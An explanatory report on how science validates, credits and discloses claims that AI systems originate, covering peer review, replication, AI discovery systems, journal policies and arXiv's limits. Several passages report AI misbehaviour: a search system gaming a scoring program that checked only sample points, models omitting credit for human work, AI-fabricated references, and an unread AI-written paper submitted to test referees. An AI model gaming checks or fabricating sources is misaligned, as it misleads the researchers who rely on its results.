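# How scientific claims originated by AI systems are validated and accepted

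## How does a scientific claim become accepted, and what changes when an AI system originates it?

Scientific claims become established knowledge through a mixture of testing and social agreement. Researchers propose, check and publish a claim, and over the years their colleagues either build on it or drop it. For most of the history of science, people did all of this work. Machines have made occasional discoveries since at least 2009. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam, a robot that planned and ran its own experiments, made a discovery about yeast genetics that year. AI systems now commonly prove theorems, suggest drugs, design materials and draft whole papers. An AI-originated claim is a scientific claim whose central idea, proof or design came from an AI system, regardless of who wrote it up. Journals, funders and prize committees developed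 around human authors working at human speed, and they now have to decide how to handle such claims.

Validation means the checks that show whether a claim is true, such as proof checking, experiment or replication. Acceptance is the point at which a research community treats the claim as established and builds on it. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin similarly distinguishes the approval that ideas deserve from the approval they get. A claim can be validated without being accepted. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis cut deaths in a Vienna maternity ward by making doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution, but much of the medical profession ignored or rejected the finding for years. A field can also build on a claim that nobody has tested properly, which is probably more common and is the greater worry with AI.

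Validation also comes in degrees. A claim may be speculative, have some observational support, have survived an experiment, or have held up when independent teams repeated the work. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes validity from novelty and importance, since an idea that is new to an AI model may already be in the literature, or may be absent from it because the idea is wrong.

### From preprint to common use

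In an invented but ordinary example, a team of education researchers claims that a ten-minute writing exercise just before an exam raises students' marks. Their evidence is a randomised trial, in which they assigned students by chance to do the exercise or sit quietly.

The team first posts a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, usually on a server such as arXiv. The server's moderators check for material that is off-topic or plainly not research, but they do not check whether the exercise works. Any reader can then look for mistakes in the paper, but no one is required to.

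The next step is peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference publishes it. A good referee will notice a missing control group, or a conclusion that goes beyond the data. But referees mostly work from the manuscript, and they miss many of the errors in it. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal sent 607 reviewers trial reports with nine major errors planted in them. The reviewers found 2.6 on average. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* mentions similar studies in which no reviewer found every error and some found none. Luck is even harder to detect from a manuscript, because the paper will look sound even if the students who did the exercise happened to be the stronger ones.

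Replication, which means repeating a study with other people and new data, can expose results that arose by chance. The largest recent evidence on how often it does so comes from SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers examined social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 49% of the 164 papers that the teams tried to replicate met the usual criterion, a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. The effects in the replications were also less than half as large, with a correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.25 in the originals.

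*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applied thirteen measures of success, which gave replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The teams tried to replicate only positive findings, so some shrinkage in the effects was bound to occur. The result means that publication is weak evidence that a claim will survive replication, but it does not show that half of these papers were false.

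Other checks take fewer resources than a replication, and each catches different problems. Rerunning the original analysis on the original data exposes calculation errors, but SCORE found the data available for only 24% of 600 papers. Of the 143 papers that the teams could test, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. Giving the same data to other analysts shows how much a result depends on one team's choices, and about a quarter of such reanalyses failed to reach the original conclusion. The Center for Open Science reports that these measures correlate only weakly with one another, so passing one is little evidence that a claim would pass the others. Even a successful replication can repeat a bias in the original study, for example if the teachers marking the exams know who did the exercise and the new team copies that arrangement.

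Finally, other people use the claim. Schools adopt the exercise, and researchers design new studies that take its effect for granted. This use is acceptance, and it is also a last, slow check, because work built on a false claim tends to go wrong. But the people whose work goes wrong may blame themselves rather than the claim, and many who cite a result never test it. *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses the term "verification debt" for checking that has not been done even though later work depends on the claim.

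### Tool, collaborator, originator

AI systems take part in research to very different degrees, and there is no agreed scale. *From Prompts to Context* (2026) uses three levels, and *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) uses five. Three levels are enough for discussing how claims become accepted.

An AI system is a tool when it carries out a task that a researcher has specified. For example, a biologist who asks it for a script to merge three datasets delegates some of the work but still supplies the idea and its interpretation.

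An AI system is a collaborator when it helps shape the idea but people still make the argument. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) gives an example from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric properties were connected with its signature, an algebraic quantity, but they could not say how. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so there was evidently a connection. By measuring which properties most affected the predictions, they narrowed the search to three. They used these to form a conjecture, and mathematicians proved the resulting theorem.

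The originator of a claim supplies its central idea, proof or design. Researchers asked Aletheia, a mathematical agent from Google DeepMind, to calculate certain quantities called eigenweights. People had chosen the question, but *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that Aletheia went from understanding the problem to the final calculation without human help, and found a link to another area of algebra on the way.

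These roles can overlap in practice, since one project may use AI both as a tool for the statistics and as the originator of the hypothesis. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a demanding test for giving an AI system substantive credit. The system must have generated the essential hypothesis, designed the decisive experiment or proof and produced the central interpretation, and the discovery must have been unlikely without it. Applying this test requires a provenance record, meaning the prompts, logs, code, data, model version and human choices that show how a result was produced. Without that record, a discovery made by an AI system may look the same as a human idea that the system rephrased.

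### How originating systems work

One common design is a search that generates candidates and scores them, as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains this design with the puzzle of finding a network of 50 points that has as many links as possible but no triangles and no loops of four links. The traditional method starts from a random network, changes one link at a time and keeps whatever improves the score. AlphaEvolve searches among computer programs instead. A language model writes variations on the best programs so far. A scoring program, usually supplied by the user, runs each variation and grades its output, and the high scorers become the starting point for the next round. Often each program is itself a search procedure, so one slow call to the language model starts a fast search through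 millions of candidates. On 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several.

The method's results are only as reliable as the scoring program. Georgiev and colleagues encountered what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found candidates that passed the test without solving the problem, because some scoring programs checked a condition only at sample points when it had to hold everywhere.

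Many scientific ideas can't be scored with a formula, so developers use language models to criticise them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which a scientist states a research goal in plain language. One agent, a language model with its own instructions and tools, drafts hypotheses from the literature. Other agents criticise the hypotheses, compare them in a tournament and rewrite the promising ones. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, like those used for chess players, which rises when it wins a comparison. Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose as the system spent more time computing. Unlike an AlphaEvolve score, which records a measured property of an object, these ratings record the system's own judgements about arguments, and a laboratory still has to test whether the arguments are right.

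### Does it matter where a claim comes from?

The traditional view in the philosophy of science is that a claim's merit does not depend on how anyone arrived at it. Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton thought that a proper method of discovery also justified its results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*. This view spread in the nineteenth century, as scientists came to judge theories by testing their consequences. Hans Reichenbach's 1938 work gave the usual names to the distinction between arriving at an idea and defending it. The context of discovery is how people come by their ideas, and the context of justification is the evidence and reasoning with which they defend them. For example, August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, but the dream is not evidence for or against that structure.

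Neural networks seem to fit the same pattern. Nobody can say in intelligible terms why the knot network made its predictions, and Duede argues that nobody needs to, because the proof does not depend on the predictions. Duede also says the argument has a limit, because there may be no separate justification when a network's output is itself the finding, as with a predicted protein structure.

Logically, a claim poses no general difficulty just because an AI system originated it. In practice, this argument requires the justification to be thorough and independent of the discovery, and often it is neither. A single AI system may propose the hypothesis, choose the experiment, interpret the data and assess the conclusion. Adding a second AI reviewer may not help much, since, as *Discovery Foundation Models* points out, two reviewers can share the same underlying model. Referees who find fewer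 than three errors in nine are also taking a good deal on trust. That trust has rested partly on the idea having taken effort, on someone being answerable for it, and on the paper reading like the work of a competent person, and AI weakens all three grounds.

The effort of developing hypotheses used to limit how many were tested. An AI agent can produce hundreds in minutes, but testing them still takes as long as it did before. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) notes that cell lines need time to grow even in an automated laboratory. And if a larger share of the candidates are false, a larger share of those that pass an imperfect check will be false too. It is hard to say how fast the gap between generating and testing hypotheses is widening. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) suggests a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years, by extrapolating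 the length of task that AI agents can complete. This figure is best read as an illustration, because longer tasks don't necessarily mean more claims and the calculation holds human checking capacity constant.

The imbalance is most extreme in mathematics. An AI-generated proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with implications for prime numbers, consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Celik and Al-Hashimi report that the code compiles within hours, but researchers expect that understanding it may take years.

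People, like AI systems, cannot fully explain their own reasoning, but Mo argues that social accountability gives us reason to believe scientists' explanations. Scientists who give unreliable accounts lose their reputations, those who cheat face exclusion, and colleagues can question any of them. An AI system has no career to lose, and its answers to questions may not reflect how it reached the result. The people who publish the claim can still answer for it, but they may not know what happened during a run of several days. Mo proposes automatic record-keeping as a substitute, so that others can inspect the work. Such records are still scarce. Ding and colleagues examined 24 autonomous research systems, mostly in computing, and found that 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

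Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, using word patterns in the abstracts to estimate which authors had used a language model. After adopting one, authors posted between 36% and 60% more papers, depending on the server. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue for papers written without AI, but a worse chance for AI-assisted papers. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

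Detecting AI use from abstracts is imperfect, and the study cannot establish cause. It also covers older models that mostly helped with drafting, so it offers little direct evidence about claims that an AI system originated. Polished prose was never a fair sign of careful work, since it favoured native speakers of English. The largest gains in output went to researchers with Asian names, many of whom had presumably been at a disadvantage for that reason. Still, busy referees who once used prose quality to judge papers quickly can no longer rely on it. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that reviewers will turn to authors' reputations and institutions instead.

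### Where a computer can check, and where it cannot

How much this matters depends on the field. Ding and colleagues rank the available checks by whether passing guarantees that the claim is true and by how easily a system could pass with a wrong claim. Formal proof checkers come first, followed by tests that a computer can run, then physical experiments and simulators. Expert judgement comes well down the list, and an AI model's assessment of its own work comes last. Even a highly ranked check can be incomplete, because a program can produce the correct number through a wrong mechanism.

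Even in mathematics, automatic checking is not always practical. When AlphaEvolve found new constructions for a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, other AI systems proved one three-dimensional case and wrote the proof in a form that a computer could verify. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for that, so Georgiev and colleagues had to check it by hand. But a proof at least contains everything that a person or machine needs to check it.

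In most other sciences the evidence has to come from outside the paper. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, notes that biology may need laboratory tests and medicine clinical trials, and that no single method of verification covers every field. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that systems like AlphaEvolve depend on an automatic evaluator, and that complex biology, clinical medicine and social science often have none that is cheap, clear and reliable. A high-scoring catalyst design is therefore only a lead until a chemist makes the substance and measures what it does. Likewise, if an AI agent proposes a genetic change that might reverse ageing in cells, someone still has to grow the cells and wait to see whether it does.

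## Can an AI system be an author, and who answers for its claims?

A scientific paper lists its authors so that readers know whom to credit for the work and whom to question if it turns out to be wrong. When people do all the research, those who deserve the credit are usually also the ones who answer for errors. But when an AI system finds a proof, it cannot take responsibility for it, and the person who does may have contributed little more than the question. Most journals do not allow AI systems to be listed as authors and ask the human authors to disclose any they used.

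### What publishers require

Many journals follow guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). In 2023 both ruled out AI authors and told researchers to declare their use of AI. Springer Nature, Elsevier, Wiley and other large publishers updated their own instructions, according to *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025).

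Publishers broadly agree about authorship, but they ask for different disclosures. In their rules from 2023 and 2024, ICMJE asked authors to describe AI use in both the cover letter and the paper, with writing help in the acknowledgments and help with data or figures in the methods section. COPE asked authors to state in the methods section, or a similar one, which tool they used and how. *Nature* also asked for disclosure in the methods section but exempted copy-editing. *Science*, which had at first banned AI-generated text, also asked for the prompts and the tool's version. Elsevier asked for a separate statement just before the references and exempted basic spelling and grammar checks.

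He and Bu collected the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure of AI use and 1,529 had no policy that they could find. Another 27 banned authors from using AI, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

Almost all policies that permit AI use list writing and editing among the permitted uses, which reflects what chatbots were mainly good for in 2023. These policies fit less well when an AI system supplied the central idea. Under a loosely worded rule, an author could comply by writing that they "used ChatGPT in preparing this paper", whether the chatbot corrected the grammar or found the proof.

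### The argument from accountability

ICMJE had defined authorship long before chatbots existed. Under its criteria, an author has contributed substantially to the work, helped to write or revise it, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for it. An AI system can arguably contribute and write, so the case against AI authors rests on approval and accountability:

1. An author must be able to approve a paper, defend it and correct it.
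2. An AI system cannot do these things.
3. Therefore, an AI system cannot be an author.

Premise 2 is out of date if taken literally, because a current model can answer a referee's question about a lemma. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) includes proof repair among the uses of AI that mathematicians should disclose. The premise is more plausible when defending a paper means having something to lose if the paper is wrong, because a model has no career at stake. The company that runs the model may also have withdrawn that version before anyone notices the mistake. COPE also pointed out that an AI tool has no legal standing, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or sign a copyright agreement.

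Premise 1 is a publishing convention, and journals already make exceptions to it. They print the names of coauthors who died before publication. Papers from the largest physics experiments have thousands of authors, few of whom could defend every part of the analysis. Editors tolerate both practices because some living author will answer for the paper. The principle therefore seems to be that every paper needs at least one accountable author, which is weaker than requiring every author to be accountable. This weaker principle rules out an AI system as the only author of a paper but not as a coauthor.

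In *AI and Responsible Authorship*, the philosopher Robert Pennock observes that nobody would ask whether a chatbot is an author if it only flagged typing errors. The question becomes harder if the chatbot summarises the literature, and harder again if it analyses the experimental data and writes up the results. The chatbot contributes more at each step, but its ability to take responsibility stays the same. People who think of authorship mainly as credit will therefore want to add the chatbot's name at some point along this scale, while people who think of it mainly as responsibility will not. Pennock's subtitle, "Why my chatbot is not (yet) a coauthor", leaves open the possibility that a chatbot could become one.

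### Signing a proof one does not understand

Suppose someone gives a model an open problem, gets back a proof they cannot follow, and submits it under their own name. They can approve the paper only in the sense of agreeing to submit it, because they cannot defend the proof. If a referee finds a gap, the person can only pass the question back to the model. By the standard that excludes the AI system, this person is not an author either, so the paper has no author.

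In practice, a journal would probably never find out if the people who submitted a paper did not know what was in it. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, points out that no step in the review process certifies that they do. Existing paper mills sell fake research to scientists who want publications. Dolores-Cuenca, a mathematician at Yonsei University, describes a possible successor that sells correct research. One AI system would choose important mathematical questions, others would try to solve them, and a proof checker would filter the results. The company would then sell authorship of the results that passed. Some of the experts Dolores-Cuenca consulted thought this plausible within a few years and could not suggest how journals would detect it. Software that recognises AI-written text would not help, because the buyer could rewrite the paper. A poor talk about the result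 would not prove much either, since the speaker might be nervous or working in a second language.

*On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) describes a paper submitted to SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, where Kretschmer served on the programme committee. The submitters confirmed in their reply to the referees that a language model had generated the entire paper and that they had never read it. They were testing whether such a paper could get past human referees, and they planned to use the referees' comments to train their system.

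One remedy is to hold whoever signs a paper responsible for it, regardless of what they understood. According to The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, arXiv holds authors responsible for any AI output in their papers. If there is incontrovertible evidence that they did not check it, arXiv bans them for one year, and after that it accepts their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

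Such a penalty gives the signer a reason to be careful, but it does not enable them to find an error. It also has little force in Dolores-Cuenca's example, where the proof is correct and the harm is that someone gains a job, a promotion or a grant through work they did not do. The accountability argument does not address this harm, because it concerns who answers for a claim, not who deserves credit for it.

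### The case for naming the system

If the names on a paper are meant to record who made a discovery, listing only the people who asked the question is inaccurate. It could also mislead readers about how closely to check the work. A mathematician might reasonably skim a routine lemma by a careful colleague, but would want to read the same lemma closely if a model had written it and nobody had checked it.

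Some researchers have tried to credit an AI system while keeping a human responsible for the work. In February 2026 four theoretical physicists posted a preprint with a fifth author, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, whom they listed "on behalf of" the company's model ChatGPT 5.2. *What does generative AI mean for science?* reports that the physicists used the model extensively to develop the result. The arrangement acknowledges the model and gives readers a person to contact, but it is unclear how much of the physics Weil was vouching for. A conference at Stanford went further and required participants to list an AI system as first author.

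A result can also appear under a human name, with the system mentioned as a collaborator. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on his personal website on 20 November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude, the company's model.

The main attempt at a common standard is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which reserves credit for humans. It grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands in autumn 2025, where around 60 researchers and policymakers discussed how technology would affect mathematics. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) quotes one participant on the "long, arduous process" of agreeing on the text. The group published the declaration on 2 June 2026 with the endorsement of the International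 Mathematical Union. One value it aims to protect is that results have specific authors, who take credit for the discovery and responsibility for its correctness. It calls on researchers to disclose their use of AI fully and take responsibility for any AI-generated content they publish.

The declaration also gives a reason to doubt that naming the model would make the record accurate. Models learn from published mathematics and often return results without citing the people whose work they have combined. If a proof depends on an idea from an obscure paper, listing "Claude" or "OpenAI" on the title page leaves out a contributor, as does listing only the prompters. This has already caused conflict. After OpenAI released ten AI-generated results in August 2026, Howlett covered the accusations in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Torres (2026), in *No.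 025* of a newsletter about AI and science, relays an allegation by the mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun, who believe that their private discussions with ChatGPT ended up in one of those proofs.

A human name can be equally misleading. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. It came from 10,000 AI agents running for 88 hours. Torres's newsletter also reports a statement by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, that OpenAI had proposed that he write up the result as sole author. His account is one side of a dispute. If he had accepted such an offer, the paper would have complied with the usual rule against AI authors but told readers very little about where the proof came from.

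Guo proposes treating AI as a tool and judging a paper as a human contribution only after subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. People would still get credit for such things as choosing the problem, making the decisive observation and taking responsibility for the mathematics. Someone who bought a finished paper would get almost no credit, which seems right. But a lemma that deserved credit in the spring might deserve none by the autumn because a better model had been released, and evaluators would have to keep working out what the standard tools could do.

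Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want less to depend on authorship. They want mathematicians to give up an "ownership culture" of priority and publication records, and they propose that departments rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination when hiring. Discussion or an oral examination would probably expose someone who had bought a proof without understanding it, even if a single talk would not.

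Under any of these proposals, a paper could use its author list to name the people who answer for it and say separately where its ideas came from. Journals already have a place for this in the disclosure statement, where authors say which AI tools they used and for what. The statement can correct the record only if authors fill it in honestly.

### Do authors disclose?

The largest test so far is He and Bu's study of 5.2 million papers published in the 5,114 journals between January 2021 and June 2025. They estimated, mostly from the abstracts, how much of the text was AI-generated, and found that the share grew at about the same rate in journals with and without an AI policy. They take this as a sign that the policies have failed to restrain AI use. But most of the policies permit AI, so a rise in its use is not evidence that authors broke them.

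The disclosure rate is a better test. In a full-text search of 75,172 papers published since 2023, He and Bu found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. Even then, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, and about two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in those journals, which is roughly what one would expect if the policies made no difference.

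The true compliance rate is probably higher than these figures. The 76 disclosures were in methods sections and acknowledgments, but many journals ask for a separate statement before the references, and a few collect the information through a cover letter or submission form. He and Bu could not distinguish light editing, which some journals exempt, from wholesale generation. They also did not know when each journal had introduced its policy, so some papers may predate it. Even so, these problems seem unlikely to explain most of a fortyfold gap.

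Disclosure is much more common in recent mathematics. Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, opened every new paper in two arXiv categories from 14 to 18 September 2026, the week after the Navier–Stokes announcement. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, gives these counts:

| Statement in the paper | Classical analysis | Representation theory | Share of all 152 papers |
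|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 43 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 2 | 4 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 4 | 4 | 5.3% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 28 | 25 | 34.9% |

De Bie also wrote individually to every paper's authors, asking them to add a statement or commenting on the one they had. He received 33 replies, and several authors promised to add a statement when they revised. The sample covers only one week and two fields, and a paper with no statement may have involved no AI. De Bie thinks the figure of about a third underestimates the real use of AI for mathematics.

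A larger count, Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, with 6% crediting it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of this increase must come from mathematicians using AI more, so it doesn't show how much more candid they have become about it.

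### Estimating undisclosed use

To measure how candid authors are about using AI, researchers need an independent estimate of how many use it, which they usually get from vocabulary. Language models use certain words unusually often, and those words became far more common in papers after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers use the excess over the expected frequency to estimate how many papers had AI help.

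In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Kobak (2026) applied a version of this method to the full text of open-access biomedical papers and found an excess of such vocabulary in 89% of them by the end of 2025. If that figure is roughly right, nearly all researchers who use LLMs to help write their papers don't disclose it.

The weak point in these estimates is the expected frequency. Nobody can observe how scientists would be writing today if chatbots did not exist, so each estimate depends on a model of it. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026), a personal blog post by an editor of the *Open Journal of Astrophysics*, discusses this problem in a study which estimated that more than half of recent astronomy papers had AI assistance, while only a tiny fraction declared it. The observed frequencies were known almost exactly because the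 study covered hundreds of thousands of papers, but the expected frequencies still depended on the choice of model.

Software that scores individual papers has a different weakness, which is that it can mistake a change in human style for AI writing. unslop (2026), which makes an AI-text detector, scored 12,750 arXiv papers and flagged about a third of the new ones. It had set the threshold to flag only 0.4% of papers from before ChatGPT. This is a sensible precaution, but it would not prevent such mistakes if, for example, researchers have started to imitate the AI prose they read. A single paper could also score under 20% on its abstract and over 70% on its main text, which suggests that studies of abstracts miss a good deal of AI writing.

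The detector found almost no AI text in mathematics. NeuronFeed, a news site that summarised the results, gives a figure of 65% for computer science and 0.7% for mathematics, and suggests that the software may struggle with equations. Yet more than a third of the papers in De Bie's sample disclosed that AI had helped with the mathematics. The two samples cover different periods and fields, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. A detector responds to prose, so it can miss a paper in which a mathematician carefully rewrote a model's proof, and it can flag one in which a model polished the English of an entirely human proof. *GPT Editors, Not Authors* (2025) found that AI style tended to be spread evenly through preprints, which points to editing rather than to the generation of whole passages. Kobak found twice as much AI use in discussion paragraphs as in methods paragraphs. Neither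 pattern shows who had the idea, so readers still depend on the authors to tell them.

### Reasons to stay silent, and the case for a mandate

Authors have good reasons not to disclose their use of AI. *The Disclosure Tax*, an essay on the website of the mathematics department at Washington University in St. Louis, describes colleagues who use AI every day and recommend it to others but hesitate to mention it in a paper because readers might judge them for it. He and Bu suggest that authors also fear stricter scrutiny from referees, and that many are unsure how much AI use they must declare. Some of De Bie's correspondents refused to say which model they had used. Guo's way of assigning credit would strengthen these motives, because any AI use that authors disclosed could count against them.

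If disclosure is voluntary and only honest authors mention AI, any penalty for using it falls on them. De Bie recommends that every paper include a statement, even if only to say that the authors used no AI. Readers would then not have to guess what a missing statement means. Authors who wanted to hide their use of AI would have to make a false statement, which an editor can treat as misconduct if it is discovered.

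Kretschmer argues that journals and conferences should require detailed disclosure of AI use. The SODA 2027 conference had a disclosure rule, but Kretschmer found it so vague as to be "effectively useless". Authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and few of those who complied gave enough detail to help a referee. Of the 42 papers assigned to Kretschmer, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI, and about half of those were hard to spot. One received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but had not noticed that the later proofs had no substance. If its authors had disclosed that a model wrote those proofs, the referees would have known to check them.

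De Bie thinks a useful disclosure statement names the model, the theorem or section it was used for, and whether it was used to explore ideas, write proofs or review them. Authors should also declare any funding from an AI company or early access to its models. Disclosure need not take long with CTAN's *mathAIdisclose*, a free add-on for the typesetting program LaTeX, which lets authors attach a disclosure to an individual lemma or theorem and prints the disclosures as footnotes or as a list at the end.

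Compulsory disclosure would not stop a determined cheat, and Kretschmer does not claim that it would solve every problem. The buyer in Dolores-Cuenca's example would lie, and the SODA authors who were testing the referees would have had no reason to disclose their use of AI. A mandate would probably mainly affect the much larger number of researchers who use AI responsibly and are unsure whether to mention it, since answering a routine question put to everyone carries less stigma than volunteering the information. Mathematics may soon provide a test, because Springer has told the editors of De Bie's journal that it will require an AI statement with every new submission by the end of 2026.

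## How are preprint servers and journals coping with the volume of AI-assisted papers?

Disclosure statements help only if someone has time to read the papers that contain them, and that time is getting scarcer. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), the post announcing its latest limits. The previous doubling took eight years, from 2016 to 2024. Annual growth has risen from about 10% to about 40%. arXiv has about 300 volunteer moderators, according to Cutts's *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (2026), which works out to about 135 papers each in September 2026. Staff and moderators also had almost 9,000 support tickets to handle.

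Submissions are growing unevenly across fields. Those to arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold in two years (Avasthi, 2026). Harlev (2026) reports in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* that monthly submissions have almost doubled since 2025 in the most affected fields of mathematics, such as combinatorics. The economics blogger paulgp, however, finds no sharp rise in economics papers on arXiv, and notes that in almost every data source the number of papers was rising long before AI.

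An increase in papers does not necessarily mean a decline in quality. Harlev, a PhD student at Cornell, got a proof of a well-known conjecture in queueing theory from GPT-5.6 in a single attempt. Harlev does not know how much of the growth in mathematics papers comes from results like this, but suspects that at least some of it comes from "slop papers". arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that rejection rates have risen and that the number of papers held for closer review has risen even faster.

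Journals are under similar pressure. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) reports that editors made 43% more decisions on submissions in 2025 than in 2022. Desk rejections, where an editor turns down a paper without sending it to referees, grew by 72%, and the number per accepted paper rose from 1.69 to 2.49. This implies that acceptances rose by only about 17%. The average submission may have got worse, though overworked editors may also have become stricter.

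### arXiv's successive rules

arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the paper meets the server's usual standards. Its first restriction concerned papers that report no new research. In autumn 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review elsewhere. 404 Media quotes arXiv's complaint that the flood of new ones were "little more than annotated bibliographies". The Decoder explains that arXiv had never officially accepted these types of paper, and that moderators had let them in at their discretion. The change did not affect ordinary research papers.

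Since 21 January 2026, arXiv has required first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Previously, an email address from a university or research institute was enough. Jones (2026) describes the new rule as an attempt to curb a growing number of fraudulent submissions. Some newcomers may have heard of arXiv from a chatbot. Data & Society reports that the son of Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. The chatbot produced a complete paper, with figures and references, and step-by-step instructions for submitting it to arXiv.

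The one-year ban for unchecked AI output followed in May 2026. According to 404 Media, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said the evidence that would trigger it includes references to papers that do not exist and leftover remarks by the model, such as a note to replace the illustrative data with real numbers. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the condition that a peer-reviewed venue must first accept an author's later papers applies only in some cases and typically ends after three such papers.

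Sigurðsson's reason for adding penalties was to stop newcomers and bad actors from trying repeatedly, according to a quote on the blog Economist Writing Every Day. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv might be unable to police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026).

### Two papers a month

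Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month across all subjects. Nobody may have more than three submissions in progress at once, a limit that theHigherGeometer (2026) dates to 2024. Moderators could already restrict people who submitted far more than anyone could plausibly write. Boboris explains that AI has put this practical limit on a person's output in doubt, and calls the monthly cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools. In a statement that Gault (2026) reproduces, Dietterich says that a relatively small proportion of authors take up so much of moderators' time that other people's papers can wait days or weeks.

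Rejected papers count towards the cap, since they take up moderators' time too. But the cap applies only to the person who uploads a paper, so a professor whose ten students each upload one is unaffected. telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different coauthors submit. Avasthi points out that a paper mill can do the same, while a small laboratory that finishes three papers at once, or a student posting the chapters of a thesis, has to plan around the limit.

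Avasthi would prefer arXiv to act against the few authors it blames, but identifying them takes moderators' time, which arXiv is short of. Avasthi proposes giving much of this work to software, which could check whether a paper's statistics follow from its data, and speeding up papers that come with data, code and a record of how AI was used. This seems a better long-term arrangement than a cap, but arXiv would have to build and test it first. In the meantime, the cap delays most honest authors by a few weeks.

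Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 4% more than in September, compared with the 3% or so expected from the average growth of the previous two years. One month is too short to judge the cap, and total submissions are a poor measure of its effect. Even if everyone had submitted the maximum of two papers, the total would have required about 21,000 people, so the cap cannot do much about growth that comes from many people writing slightly more. Shorter delays for other authors would be better evidence that it works.

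Prolific authors told Times Higher Education that their output can be explained. This is probably true for some of them, since the head of a large research group may be a coauthor on dozens of papers that other people mostly wrote.

Some other servers have gone further. Cutts reports that OSF Preprints, which belongs to the Center for Open Science, paused submissions indefinitely in August 2025. The social science server SocArXiv turned away most papers about AI, regardless of quality, for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the server did this to ease pressure on moderators and gain time to write a policy.

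### Fabricated references

Applied Symbiotic Intelligence's *Six Times the Rate* describes the largest audit of references to papers that do not exist. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They examined 126 million references in 2.5 million biomedical papers from PubMed Central, a free online archive. One paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The Next Web reports that the researchers attribute the increase to AI writing tools.

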